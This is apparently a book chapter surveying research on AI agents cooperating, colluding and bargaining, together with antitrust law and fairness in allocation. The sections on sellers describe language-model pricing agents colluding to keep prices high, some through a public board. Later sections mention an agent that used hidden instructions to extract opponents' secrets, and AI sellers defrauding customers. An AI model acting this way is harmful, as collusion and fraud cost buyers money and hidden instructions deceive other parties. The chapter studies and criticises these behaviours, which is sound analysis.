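Conditional cooperation gives self-interested agents a reason to contribute. A conditional cooperator contributes in the first round and continues only while the others do. Suppose three agents follow this rule and stop for good once anyone free rides. The fourth can then gain 5 by free riding once, but it loses 10 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always d, the expected loss is 10d/(1−d). This is more than 5 whenever d is above one third, so even a purely self-interested agent will then contribute.

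The rule only works if agents can see what the others contributed. Stopping for good is also drastic, since one faulty sensor could end cooperation permanently. An agent that stops contributing to a common pool also hurts the loyal contributors, not just the free rider. Current models don't reliably find a better rule by themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a similar game, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another but all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

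### Loke's case for cooperating first

Loke (2021), in *Designed to Cooperate*, argues that machines in public spaces should cooperate by default. His first premise is that driverless cars, delivery robots and cleaning robots with different owners will increasingly compete for the same roads, kerbs and walkways. He adds that they would all work better if they cooperated. Cars could, for instance, help one another find parking or plan routes together to avoid jams.

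Loke takes his moral premise from Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. Loke thinks "cooperate first" passes this test, and concludes that a machine in a shared space behaves unethically if it doesn't try to cooperate before considering anything else. He also suggests that cities could certify robots as cooperative before letting them onto the streets.

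Loke illustrates the benefits with a game called the stag hunt. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. Either can catch a rabbit alone and get 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both do best by cooperating. But if the rabbit were worth 5, "cooperate first" would lead them to hunt the stag and get 4 each instead of 5. Loke therefore offers a second principle, based on the work of the economist John Roemer. Each machine should choose the action that would give it the best result if all of them took it. When the rabbit is worth 5, that means hunting separately.

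The stag hunt is an easier problem than the four-agent pool. A hunter who is confident that the other will go for the stag wants to go too, and with the original payoffs a three-in-four chance is enough. Certification could provide that confidence. In the pool, an agent that is certain the others will contribute can still gain 5 by keeping its money. Many situations on the street are probably more like the pool, because a robot that pushes through while the others give way arrives first. Loke concedes that others may take advantage of a cooperative machine, and that cooperating may sometimes be ethical but leave the machine worse off. To prevent such exploitation, a certification scheme would also have to remove robots that push through.

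One objection to a universal rule for machines is that it doesn't settle what their owners are owed. A courier who is paid per delivery loses money whenever her robot waits, while a city loses little when its cleaning robot waits. The courier bought her robot to deliver parcels and may never have agreed to the rule. Loke mentions that the requirements of a machine's stakeholders may conflict with cooperating. He treats this as a difficulty for his principle but doesn't resolve it.

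The best reply is that the courier has no better claim to the pavement than anyone else, so she can't authorise her robot to take more than its share. She is entitled to a robot that delivers as fast as the common rules allow, just as a driver may hurry but must stop at red lights. This seems right for public space, provided the rules also bind her competitors. Otherwise she loses out to them, like the generous owners in the pool. But the reply doesn't settle what the common rule should be. Robots could take strict turns, bid with karma points or give way to whichever is in a greater hurry. Everyone could follow any of these rules, but the courier would do better under some than others.

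Agents could instead learn when to cooperate. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) built simulated agents whose dispositions, modelled on virtues, change with experience. He reports that they learned to handle cooperation problems. But they learned from a reward that represents what it means for an agent to flourish. A designer has to define that reward, and it may not take the courier into account.

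### An allocator that learned to forgive

Whoever controls a common resource can penalise a free rider without hurting everyone else. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI allocator to do this and tested it on people. In their game, the allocator divides a pool of up to 200 units among four players. Each player decides how much of their share to return, and whatever they return grows by 40%. If the allocator divides a full pool equally and everyone returns five-sevenths of their share, the pool refills and each player keeps about 14 units a round. A player who returns nothing keeps 50, but if everyone does this, the pool is empty and the game ends.

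The researchers compared the trained allocator with three simple rules. One gave every player the same amount, another gave in proportion to what each had returned in the previous round, and the third was an even mix of the two. To train the allocator, they built neural networks that imitated human players. The allocator practised on these virtual players and received a reward for the total amount the players kept. Then 160 groups of four people played for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under the trained allocator and 40 under each rule.

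| Rule | Games that lasted to the end with at least one active player | Games that lasted to the end with all four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Trained allocator | 65% | More than a third |

Under equal shares, players lost nothing by free riding until the pool collapsed, which it usually did. The proportional rule kept more games going, but a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next. That player then had nothing to return and was excluded for the rest of the game.

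The trained allocator divided the units more equally when the pool was full, and favoured the players who returned more when it was low. It cut off players who returned nothing, typically for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. This is a forgiving form of conditional cooperation that penalises only the free rider. Koster and colleagues report that the players' total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4.

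The training rewarded only the total, which corresponds to setting α to zero, so the greater equality was a by-product. Players who have nothing can't return anything, so keeping everyone in the game increased the total. The same training would presumably have done little to protect someone who could never return much, such as a farmer with poor soil.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the allocator. It divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, and the equal part grows as the pool fills. When the pool is 90% full, the rule divides about a tenth of it equally, and at 97% about half. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the trained allocator, and their earnings were more equal. A retrained allocator later produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, but again with more inequality.

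Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. This may be partly because they got a plain description of how the simple rule worked but were told only the trained allocator's goal. Even so, a water authority would have good reason to choose a rule that farmers can check over one that yields slightly more.

The authority should be more careful about copying the temporary exclusions. Each unit in the game was worth less than a penny, so a player who missed five rounds lost part of a small bonus, but a farmer without water for five weeks in summer could lose the whole crop. An allocator for a real aquifer would probably need to guarantee everyone a minimum and penalise free riders only by withholding water above that minimum.

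### Bots in human groups

Most agents will take part in groups alongside people rather than control a resource. If people are conditional cooperators, an agent that always contributes might encourage them to contribute too. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, planted artificial players that gave everything or nothing in online games, and found that people generally behaved like conditional cooperators.

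But a generous bot doesn't always help. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which a few undercover bots that always cooperate increased cooperation, especially when spread widely through the group. People tend to wait for someone else to cooperate first, but once they see many cooperators they become more likely to exploit them. People also cooperate less when they know they are dealing with a bot.

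*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) compared several kinds of bot in an experiment with 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16. Each person was linked to some of the others in their group, their neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, people could cooperate by paying 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or they could pay nothing. Without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65.1% to 36.4%.

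The researchers then added 16 bots to a group, each linked to one person. Bots that always cooperated made no real difference, and neither did bots that copied their person's last move. But cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% in groups where the bots offered people the chance to cut a link with someone who had just refused to cooperate. When the bots instead offered people a link to someone cooperative, cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%, because the new links gave free riders more people to exploit.

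Cooperators gained most from the link-cutting bots. They gradually came to earn more than the free riders, which didn't happen with the other bots. Free riders lost partners, although some began to cooperate. The effect also held when people knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them, so an honest agent could use this method. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only eight groups for each kind of bot.

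Shirado and Christakis also raised cooperation with a single bot linked to five people. It suggested cutting links to free riders and, once all of a person's neighbours were cooperating, adding a link to another cooperator. Later in the game, more than half of its suggestions were to add links, an approach that had failed when other bots relied on it from the start. Cooperation in these experiments depended less on the bots' generosity than on whether people could leave those who exploited them.

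### When sellers take turns

Sellers' agents can cooperate too. Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and two sellers can each supply it at a cost of 4. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to 4, and the buyer gains close to 6. If their agents agree to charge 9 and take turns making the sale, the buyer gains only 1 and the seller whose turn it is gains 5. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, with a total surplus of 6. But if there is another buyer who would pay at most 7, he buys the good when the sellers compete but not when they charge 9, so a surplus of 3 is lost.

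The two agents treat each other well, sharing the sales evenly and holding back when either could take more. The agent whose turn it isn't could offer the good at 8.99 and gain almost 5 at once, but the other agent would then start competing and the turn-taking would end. If the chance of another sale is always d, waiting is worth 5d/(1−d²), because the agent earns 5 at every second sale, starting with the next one. That is more than 5 when d is above about 0.62. So conditional cooperation, which could save the farmers' aquifer, can also keep the price at 9.

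In Anthropic's multi-agent study, three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost of 10 played a pricing game, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded when it removed every direct channel, matching prices to the penny through a public listings board. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, since competing sellers with equal costs also charge the same price, and buyers lose only if that price stays well above cost.

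Other researchers have found similar behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and, without communicating, divided the markets between themselves, an arrangement much like taking turns. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses work by Fish and colleagues on whether language-model agents reach high prices without being told to collude.

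How a company sets up its pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices in repeated markets where buyers choose the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the full history of prices, including their rivals', and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when they played against agents of the same kind. Agents that saw only a summary and updated a range of possible prices every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers mixed set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

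Real markets also differ from experiments in which every seller uses the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that differences between agents make high prices harder to sustain, because a less patient agent has more reason to undercut. More sellers also make collusion harder, though Anthropic still saw it with eight agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations. The study found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did.

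### What American law covers

The main American law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Sellers who independently match a rival's public price don't break it, even if buyers pay more as a result. A question in recent lawsuits has therefore been whether sellers' use of the same pricing software can amount to an agreement.

Two federal appeals courts have considered cases about hotels that used software from the same company, Cendyn. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels. According to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, the court ruled that licensing software that makes non-binding recommendations does not restrain trade, at least when nobody alleges that the recommendations rely on competitors' confidential information. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a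 case about Atlantic City casino-hotels. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

According to Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026), the Atlantic City plaintiffs allege that the software pooled live, non-public data on prices and occupancy supplied by the hotels. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that anyone fixed prices. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that such claims can go forward if rivals pooled confidential data, and otherwise fail.

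Kelley Drye's *McDonald's AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026) quotes a Justice Department official who said that criminal enforcement is possible when competitors share a pricing tool and understand that it will use their private data to set one another's prices. California has gone further than federal law. Since January 2026, it has expressly prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to fix prices, according to Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026). LexBlog's *2025 Antitrust Round Up* (2026) adds that the state bans using such an algorithm to coerce someone into adopting a recommended price.

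Anthropic's agents that agreed on minimum prices in a private channel did what human price-fixers do. But the hotel cases don't settle whether an agreement between two programs counts as an agreement between their owners if the owners knew nothing about it. Section 1 would be even harder to apply to the agents that matched prices on a public board, because they exchanged no promises and pooled no private data. A buyer could pay just as much in that case and have no claim under it.

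### The people outside the group

Whether agents should cooperate depends largely on whether their cooperation benefits or burdens people outside the group. If the farmers' agents limit pumping, the town that uses the same aquifer benefits too. Delivery robots help pedestrians when they spread out to avoid blocking a pavement, but not when they form a convoy that takes up its whole width, however well they coordinate with one another. When the sellers' agents collude, everything they gain comes from buyers, and if some buyers drop out, buyers lose more than sellers gain.

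Loke's question about what a machine would want "all of us" to do needs the same correction. If "us" means only the sellers' agents, they would all want to charge 9, but that price is much harder to defend if "us" includes the buyers. Loke says it is unclear whether his question works for groups that include both machines and people, and pricing and pavements both involve such groups.

The distinction is less clear when farmers agree to pump less water, because they also grow less, and bread may cost more this year, as it would if they had formed a cartel. But unrestricted pumping would eventually leave everyone with less bread, so the farmers can justify limits that keep the aquifer from running dry. If they cut pumping further to push up the price of grain, they are colluding, as the sellers did.

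A burden on outsiders isn't always wrong, either. Suppose a town's only employer pays workers $15 an hour for work that is worth $30 to it, and the workers' agents agree to refuse anything below $20. The agreement costs the employer $5 an hour per worker, but it could keep that money before only because the workers had nowhere else to work. American law allows workers to bargain together through unions, even though it forbids sellers to fix prices. Agents that burden outsiders should need a justification like this, which the two sellers don't have.

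A seller's agent should therefore refuse to discuss future prices or turns with a rival's agent, even if its owner asks it to have that discussion. Loyalty doesn't require the agent to obey, since the owner has no right to fix prices herself. But refusing to talk won't prevent collusion through a public board. To prevent that, someone would have to test pricing agents against one another before companies use them, with the same data and settings they will have in the market, and check whether prices stay well above cost. A regulator or the marketplace should probably run the test, since sellers profit from high prices and have little reason to look for them.

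## Unequal agents, and whether to correct inequality in agents, market rules or taxes

Two sellers can have equally loyal and honest agents and still get different prices, because one agent bargains better. In Project Deal, the folding bicycle that sold for $65 also sold to the same buyer for $38 when a weaker model acted for the seller. The buyer kept the $27 difference. If richer people can afford better agents, bargaining through agents could widen the gap between rich and poor. Society could try to correct this in the agents, in the rules of the market, or afterwards through taxes.

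### Four copies of one market

Anthropic could compare the two bicycle sales because it ran the market four times in parallel, with the same 69 employees and the same belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one run was real, an all-Opus run with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they had answered a survey.

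The table gives the main estimates. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person, with Opus instead of Haiku | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
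| Price of the same item, with Opus buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells, with Opus selling | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Chance that an item sells, with aggressive instructions | 5.2 percentage points higher | 0.43 |
| Price paid, with aggressive instructions to the buyer's agent | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

The average item sold for about $20, so having the weaker model cost a buyer or seller 12% to 13% of the price. These price estimates are less certain than the finding on the number of deals, because people were randomly assigned a model but agents were not randomly paired to trade. Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities instead of bargaining harder, though either would put the person with Haiku at a disadvantage.

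Telling an agent to be aggressive had no clear effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but their starting prices were also about $26 higher, and the difference wasn't significant after Anthropic accounted for this. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 69 people. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues for small sums, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market competitive.

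The experiment gives no clear sign that weaker agents reduced trade overall. The four runs produced 782 deals, or about 196 per run, and the real run fell below that average even though everyone in it had Opus. Some of the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed runs may have been deals that Haiku users missed.

### Models and instructions in other experiments

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the cost of a weaker agent, they had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargain against itself, then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less.

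The sellers' losses are given as percentages of the price, so their profits fell by a larger percentage. A trader who buys a phone for $80 and sells it for $90 instead of $100 receives 10% less but loses half her profit. If the pattern holds outside the simulation, a freelancer or someone selling a used car stands to lose more from using a weak agent than a shopper does.

Poorer people don't always lose the most when agents bargain for them. One small model exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, and these failures were worse when budgets were low. But buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents revealed a high budget and then paid more than the list price.

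Zhu and colleagues used older models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine newer ones in supply-chain bargaining. The most capable models came closest to realising all the available surplus, so better agents can increase the total gain as well as take a larger share of it. They took slightly longer, at 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the least capable. Where delay was costly, the agents as a group lost about a third of the surplus.

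In the negotiation competition at MIT, 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) covers about 120,000 negotiations, whereas Clubic later reported 180,000. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but took less from each one, while dominant agents took more but created less value for the two sides combined.

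Instructions clearly mattered in this competition, but they made little difference in Project Deal, and Anthropic later found that they mattered less than the model in Project Swap. One likely reason is that the competition's entrants could test and revise their instructions, whereas Project Deal's participants gave theirs in an interview of under ten minutes. Before negotiating, the competition's best all-round agent worked out its price limits, its goals and what the other side probably wanted, instead of just following orders to be tough.

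Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make their agents equally good, because some people write better instructions than others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people without the resources or literacy to use agents may miss out on the gains, and that agents may work less well in some languages.

### When the losers are satisfied

Project Deal's participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had an Opus agent in one mixed run and a Haiku agent in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each run, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

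Perhaps the losses were too small to matter. Someone who gets a lamp she loves may not care that she paid $2 too much. The participants also saw the results of all four runs before they answered, so they had more to compare than an ordinary customer would.

But they didn't know that a weaker model had acted for them in some runs, or how much more the other side would have given. So their ratings don't show that the prices were fair, only that the deals seemed fair to them. Customers of a grocer whose scales read 2% too heavy might likewise be content for years without knowing they were overpaying.

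A skilled opponent can even make people more satisfied. The competition's best all-round agent ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it took and in the 97th for how the other side rated the experience. Its opponents may not have lost out, because it was also in the 99th percentile for creating value. The ratings came from other agents, though Vaccaro and colleagues found a moderate correlation between agents' and people's ratings. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that agents can be very warm and very dominant at once, a combination people rarely manage. A shop with such an agent could take most of the surplus and still leave its customers pleased.

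Dissatisfaction is more informative. The agent that used hidden instructions to extract its opponents' secrets took the most value, and its opponents rated it in the bottom 4%. Complaints can therefore help a marketplace catch abusive agents, but an absence of complaints doesn't show that prices are fair. Checking that requires comparing what similar people get for the same goods through different agents, as Anthropic did.

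### People who never had a negotiator

A weak agent may still be much better than none. Suppose a tenant would have accepted a rent of $1,000 because she hates haggling. Her cheap agent negotiates it down to $970, while a richer tenant's agent gets $940 for the same kind of flat. Both tenants are better off, though they now pay different rents. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would welcome the change, and removing both agents to restore equality would be levelling down.

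Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe several ways widely available agents could reduce existing inequality, such as filling in forms for public benefits, comparing prices and spotting deceptive offers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users. Some evidence suggests that generative AI helps less experienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues caution that this evidence comes from people using AI as a tool. It is unclear whether the benefit would last when agents do whole jobs by themselves. Project Deal doesn't help answer this question, because nobody in it traded without an agent.

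The case for cheap agents is weaker when people compete for the same thing. If two tenants want the same flat and the richer tenant's agent answers every advertisement within a second, the poorer tenant may do worse than when everyone had to telephone. She may also face many agents at once. Sharp and colleagues treat the number of agents a person can run as a source of inequality, alongside the agents' quality and whether the person can get one at all. A cheap agent probably helps her most against a landlord or a company and least against a rival with better agents.

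### Correcting inequality through the agent's conduct

An agent that must be honest with the other side and may not exploit its mistakes already gives up some of the advantage of being stronger. For example, it can't use hidden instructions to learn the tenant's maximum rent. A developer could go further and design agents to hold back whenever they face a weaker one. In Project Deal, Opus agents sold to Haiku buyers for an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when the buyer also had Opus. Part of that gap may reflect differences in the items, but an Opus agent designed to hold back might have asked the Haiku buyers for less.

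However, a weak agent is not a reliable sign that its owner is poor. A rich person may use a free agent out of indifference, while a struggling trader may pay for the best one because her income depends on it. If agents conceded more to weaker agents, people would also have a reason to make their own agents seem weak. Asking for proof of income would solve that, but few people would want to show their payslip to a stranger's agent for an everyday purchase such as a lamp.

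Instructions can change how a selling agent behaves. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a mechanic often does. The rate of fraud by AI sellers was close to either zero or 100%, depending on their objective. It was often near 100% when they were self-interested or had no stated objective.

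AI sellers instructed to dislike inequality charged about as much as human sellers had in an earlier experiment, where prices were between 5.2 and 5.8. Competition pushed the other AI sellers' prices down to between 2.7 and 4.7. Aiming for equal outcomes can mean protecting the seller's income too, so customers may pay more. A duty of honesty is a more direct way to stop mechanics from selling unnecessary repairs.

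### Correcting it through the rules of the market

Rules can make bargaining skill matter less. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that existing technical standards let agents reach a resource, pay for it and prove their identity, but don't determine who gets it when many agents want it. One option is a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

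Suppose three people would pay at most $80, $60 and $50 for the bicycle, and their agents bid those amounts. The first person wins and pays $60, the second-highest bid. A lower bid wouldn't have reduced her price, and would have lost her the bicycle if it fell below $60. A higher bid would have mattered only if someone else had bid more than $80, and winning would then have meant paying more than the bicycle was worth to her. A simple agent that bids its owner's maximum therefore does as well as a sophisticated one. The rule doesn't help people who can't afford to bid.

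Tomašev and colleagues propose addressing inequality between agents by giving everyone the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who in 1981 described shipwreck survivors receiving equal numbers of clamshells and bidding for everything on an uninhabited island. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if no survivor would prefer someone else's share, including any leftover shells, to their own.

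For example, suppose Ana and Ben have 100 tokens each, and a shared computer has ten daytime slots and ten night slots. Ana values a daytime slot three times as much as a night slot, and Ben values a night slot twice as much as a daytime slot. At 10 tokens a slot, Ana buys all the daytime slots and Ben buys all the night slots, and neither would swap shares. But if Ana had 500 tokens, daytime slots would sell for 45 tokens and night slots for 15. She would buy every daytime slot and a third of the night slots, and Ben would prefer her share to his own.

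When everyone has equal tokens, people's shares differ because of what they want, not how rich they are. That seems right for a resource nobody has earned, such as time on a publicly funded computer, but it is harder to justify for a bicycle that already has an owner.

Equal tokens also don't make the agents equally good. If Ben's agent misreads the market and pays 20 tokens a slot, Ben gets only five. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more effectively and make better use of what they win. They add that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to take part. Dworkin saw a similar problem with unequal talents, and proposed taxes modelled on the insurance people would have bought against having little talent.

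A minimum standard would address the quality of agents more directly. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone should have access to an agent good enough to be useful. A government could provide one or subsidise private ones, though relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes another proposal, which is to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. This might suit private sellers. But a tenant with a basic agent would lose access to every landlord with a good one, unless landlords had to use a basic agent to deal with her.

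Disclosure would be cheaper than either. A marketplace could tell people how much users of their model typically pay compared with users of other models, and let them switch. It should tell only the agent's owner, because a seller who learns that a buyer has a weak agent may ask for more.

### Kaplow and Shavell's argument for taxes

Many economists would leave these rules alone and help poorer people through taxes and payments. *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the best-known argument for this. The paper is about courts and legal rules, but its reasoning also applies to agents that set prices to favour the poor.

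Their first premise is that redistribution from high earners weakens the incentive to earn, whatever the method. Suppose high earners pay 30% in income tax and a legal rule transfers another 1% of their income to the poor. High earners then keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, as they would under a 31% tax, so they have the same incentive to work.

The second premise is that a rule designed to redistribute also distorts the activity it governs. If courts made rich people pay higher damages for accidents and poor people lower ones, for example, the rich would spend too much on avoiding accidents and the poor too little.

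The third premise is that the government can set taxes so that people at each income level pay or receive what they did under the rule. The government could therefore return to the efficient rule, adjust taxes, and leave everyone with the same income and the same reason to work. This would eliminate the waste, and the government could use the savings to make everyone better off.

Suppose agents could make 100 deals, each between a richer and a poorer person and each with a surplus of 20. Neutral agents split the surplus equally. If every agent instead shifts the price by 3 in the poorer person's favour, some richer people stop using the market and ten deals are lost. The shift transfers 3 to the poorer person in each of the remaining 90 deals, or 270 in total, but the ten lost deals would have created a surplus of 200.

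| Arrangement | Deals | Poorer side's gain | Richer side's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agents, no transfer | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents that tilt prices by 3 | 90 | 1,170 | 630 | 1,800 |
| Neutral agents, then a transfer of 270 | 100 | 1,270 | 730 | 2,000 |

Both sides gain 100 more with neutral agents and a transfer than with the tilt. The transfer would still be better if it were expensive to run. A tax of 370 would leave the richer side with 630, the same as under the tilt, and the poorer side would need only 170 of it to reach the 1,170 it gets under the tilt. The government could lose up to 200 of the tax before the poorer side did worse.

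This result depends on the ten lost deals, a figure chosen for illustration. If the tilt drove nobody away, it would work as well as the transfer. If the richer people found other partners outside the market, the loss would be less than 200.

Kaplow and Shavell also give practical reasons to prefer taxes. People who make contracts can cancel out a redistributive rule by adjusting their prices. Similarly, a landlord who knows that his agent will take $30 off the rent for poorer tenants can advertise the flat at $30 more. Lawsuits reach only the few people involved in them, and an agent's concessions would reach only people who trade through agents. An income tax covers everyone who earns, and the tax office already has the income information that a bargaining agent lacks.

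Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies only to rules that give up efficiency to change the overall distribution of income. If two neighbours earn the same wage but one always has the worse agent, an ordinary income tax treats them alike and leaves that difference in place. Banning hidden instructions, or helping people get agents that find more worthwhile trades, need not sacrifice any efficiency, so the argument gives no reason to oppose such measures if they are worth their cost.

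### If the transfer never comes

One objection is that the legislature may never enact the transfer. The choice is then between the first two rows of the table, and the tilt gives the poorer side 170 more and costs the richer side 370. At least for someone who cares only about welfare, this is an improvement if a dollar does the poorer side more than about 2.2 times as much good as it does the richer side. That is likely when a cleaner sells to a millionaire, but much less likely when someone sells a lamp to a colleague.

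Kaplow and Shavell consider a version of this reply about courts. They doubt that judges could redistribute much without attracting legislators' attention, and note that the idea raises questions about the role of courts in a democracy. An AI company has an even weaker mandate than a judge. It might escape notice more easily, since Project Deal's participants rated deals as fair despite price gaps of 12% or more, but that isn't a reason to let it redistribute.

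*When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* lists conditions under which legal rules should do some of the redistribution, including tax evasion and incentives that people don't fully notice. Someone who hides her income from the tax office might still pay more through a redistributive rule. And if people don't notice that a rule costs them more as they earn more, it won't discourage them from working. For agents, though, that second advantage would depend on hiding from owners what their agents give away, which no loyal agent could do.

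Another reply is that money can't replace everything people lose. If a better agent takes the last hospital appointment this month, a tax credit next spring won't treat the patient who missed out. The same is true of a school place or a chance to be heard in a public consultation. Sharp and colleagues consider treating access to agents as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want. The idea is most convincing where people can't get a service without an agent. A right to an agent would then resemble the right to a lawyer in a criminal trial. A hospital could also keep some appointments for patients who telephone.

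Agents also trade across borders, but tax systems redistribute only within them. A translator in Kenya may sell her work to a publisher in Germany, and if the publisher's agent beats down her fee, German taxes won't compensate her. Sharp and colleagues warn that governments might even allow companies to export only weaker versions of their best agents. A shared marketplace could apply the same minimum standard or auction rule to both sides. It couldn't replace a tax system, but it may be the only correction available to the translator.

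### One sharing agent among partisan ones

A developer might build the tilt into its own agents without waiting for governments or marketplaces to act. Suppose one seller's agent makes 20 sales a year and takes 3 off the price of the half that go to poorer buyers, which costs her 30 a year. If other people's agents are partisan, she gets nothing back when she buys from someone richer. In a market with thousands of sellers, her 30 makes almost no difference to overall inequality.

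The money she gives up may not even go to the right people. Buyers' agents that search for low prices will soon find her, and some will claim that their owners are poor. She may be poorer than many of her customers. In effect, the developer has taxed her for her choice of agent, while richer sellers who use other agents pay nothing, like free riders on a common resource. She would have good reason to change agents, and if enough people did so, the developer would have to drop the policy or lose its business.

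A common standard would spread that cost. If every agent tilted prices, the seller would give up 3 when she was the richer party and gain 3 when she was the poorer one. But the standard wouldn't remove the waste that Kaplow and Shavell identified. In the second row of the table, all the agents already tilt, and ten deals are still lost. Tilting is therefore a poor common standard wherever taxes and transfers can redistribute instead.

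Minimum quality standards and published price comparisons are better candidates. Both could reduce the losses of people with weak agents without making any agent give away its owner's money. But they too need to apply to everyone. If only one company published how badly its cheapest agent bargains, it would lose customers to rivals whose agents might be no better. Honesty, however, shouldn't depend on a common rule, and an agent shouldn't deceive the other side even if every rival does. A marketplace should still enforce honesty so that the owners of honest agents don't lose business to people whose agents lie.

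## AI that allocates scarce public goods by need or expected benefit

Because money can't replace a kidney or a place to live, public bodies usually hand out such goods directly. Many now use software to rank applicants. The software can put first those in greatest need or those who would benefit most, and these are often different people.

### How institutions already choose

Hospitals, schools and housing offices had rules for allocating scarce goods long before they had algorithms. In his 1992 book *Local Justice*, the political theorist Jon Elster studied how each institution comes to combine principles such as need, benefit, waiting time and desert in its own way. American kidney rules, for example, give credit for time spent waiting and extra priority to anyone who once donated an organ, a form of desert. A selective school ignores waiting time and looks at test scores. Elster calls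 this justice local because a rule that suits kidneys may not suit school places.

In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2021) argues that designers of allocation algorithms should begin from the rules institutions already use. Computer scientists mostly borrow their objectives from economics, such as the utilitarian sum, maximin or the Nash product, but institutions often follow rules that match none of these. Homeless services in most of the United States put the most vulnerable first. Some elite schools pick the pupils who will do best afterwards, even if the school contributes little to their success. Military medics treat the wounded who would gain most, passing over those who will recover anyway and those too badly hurt to save.

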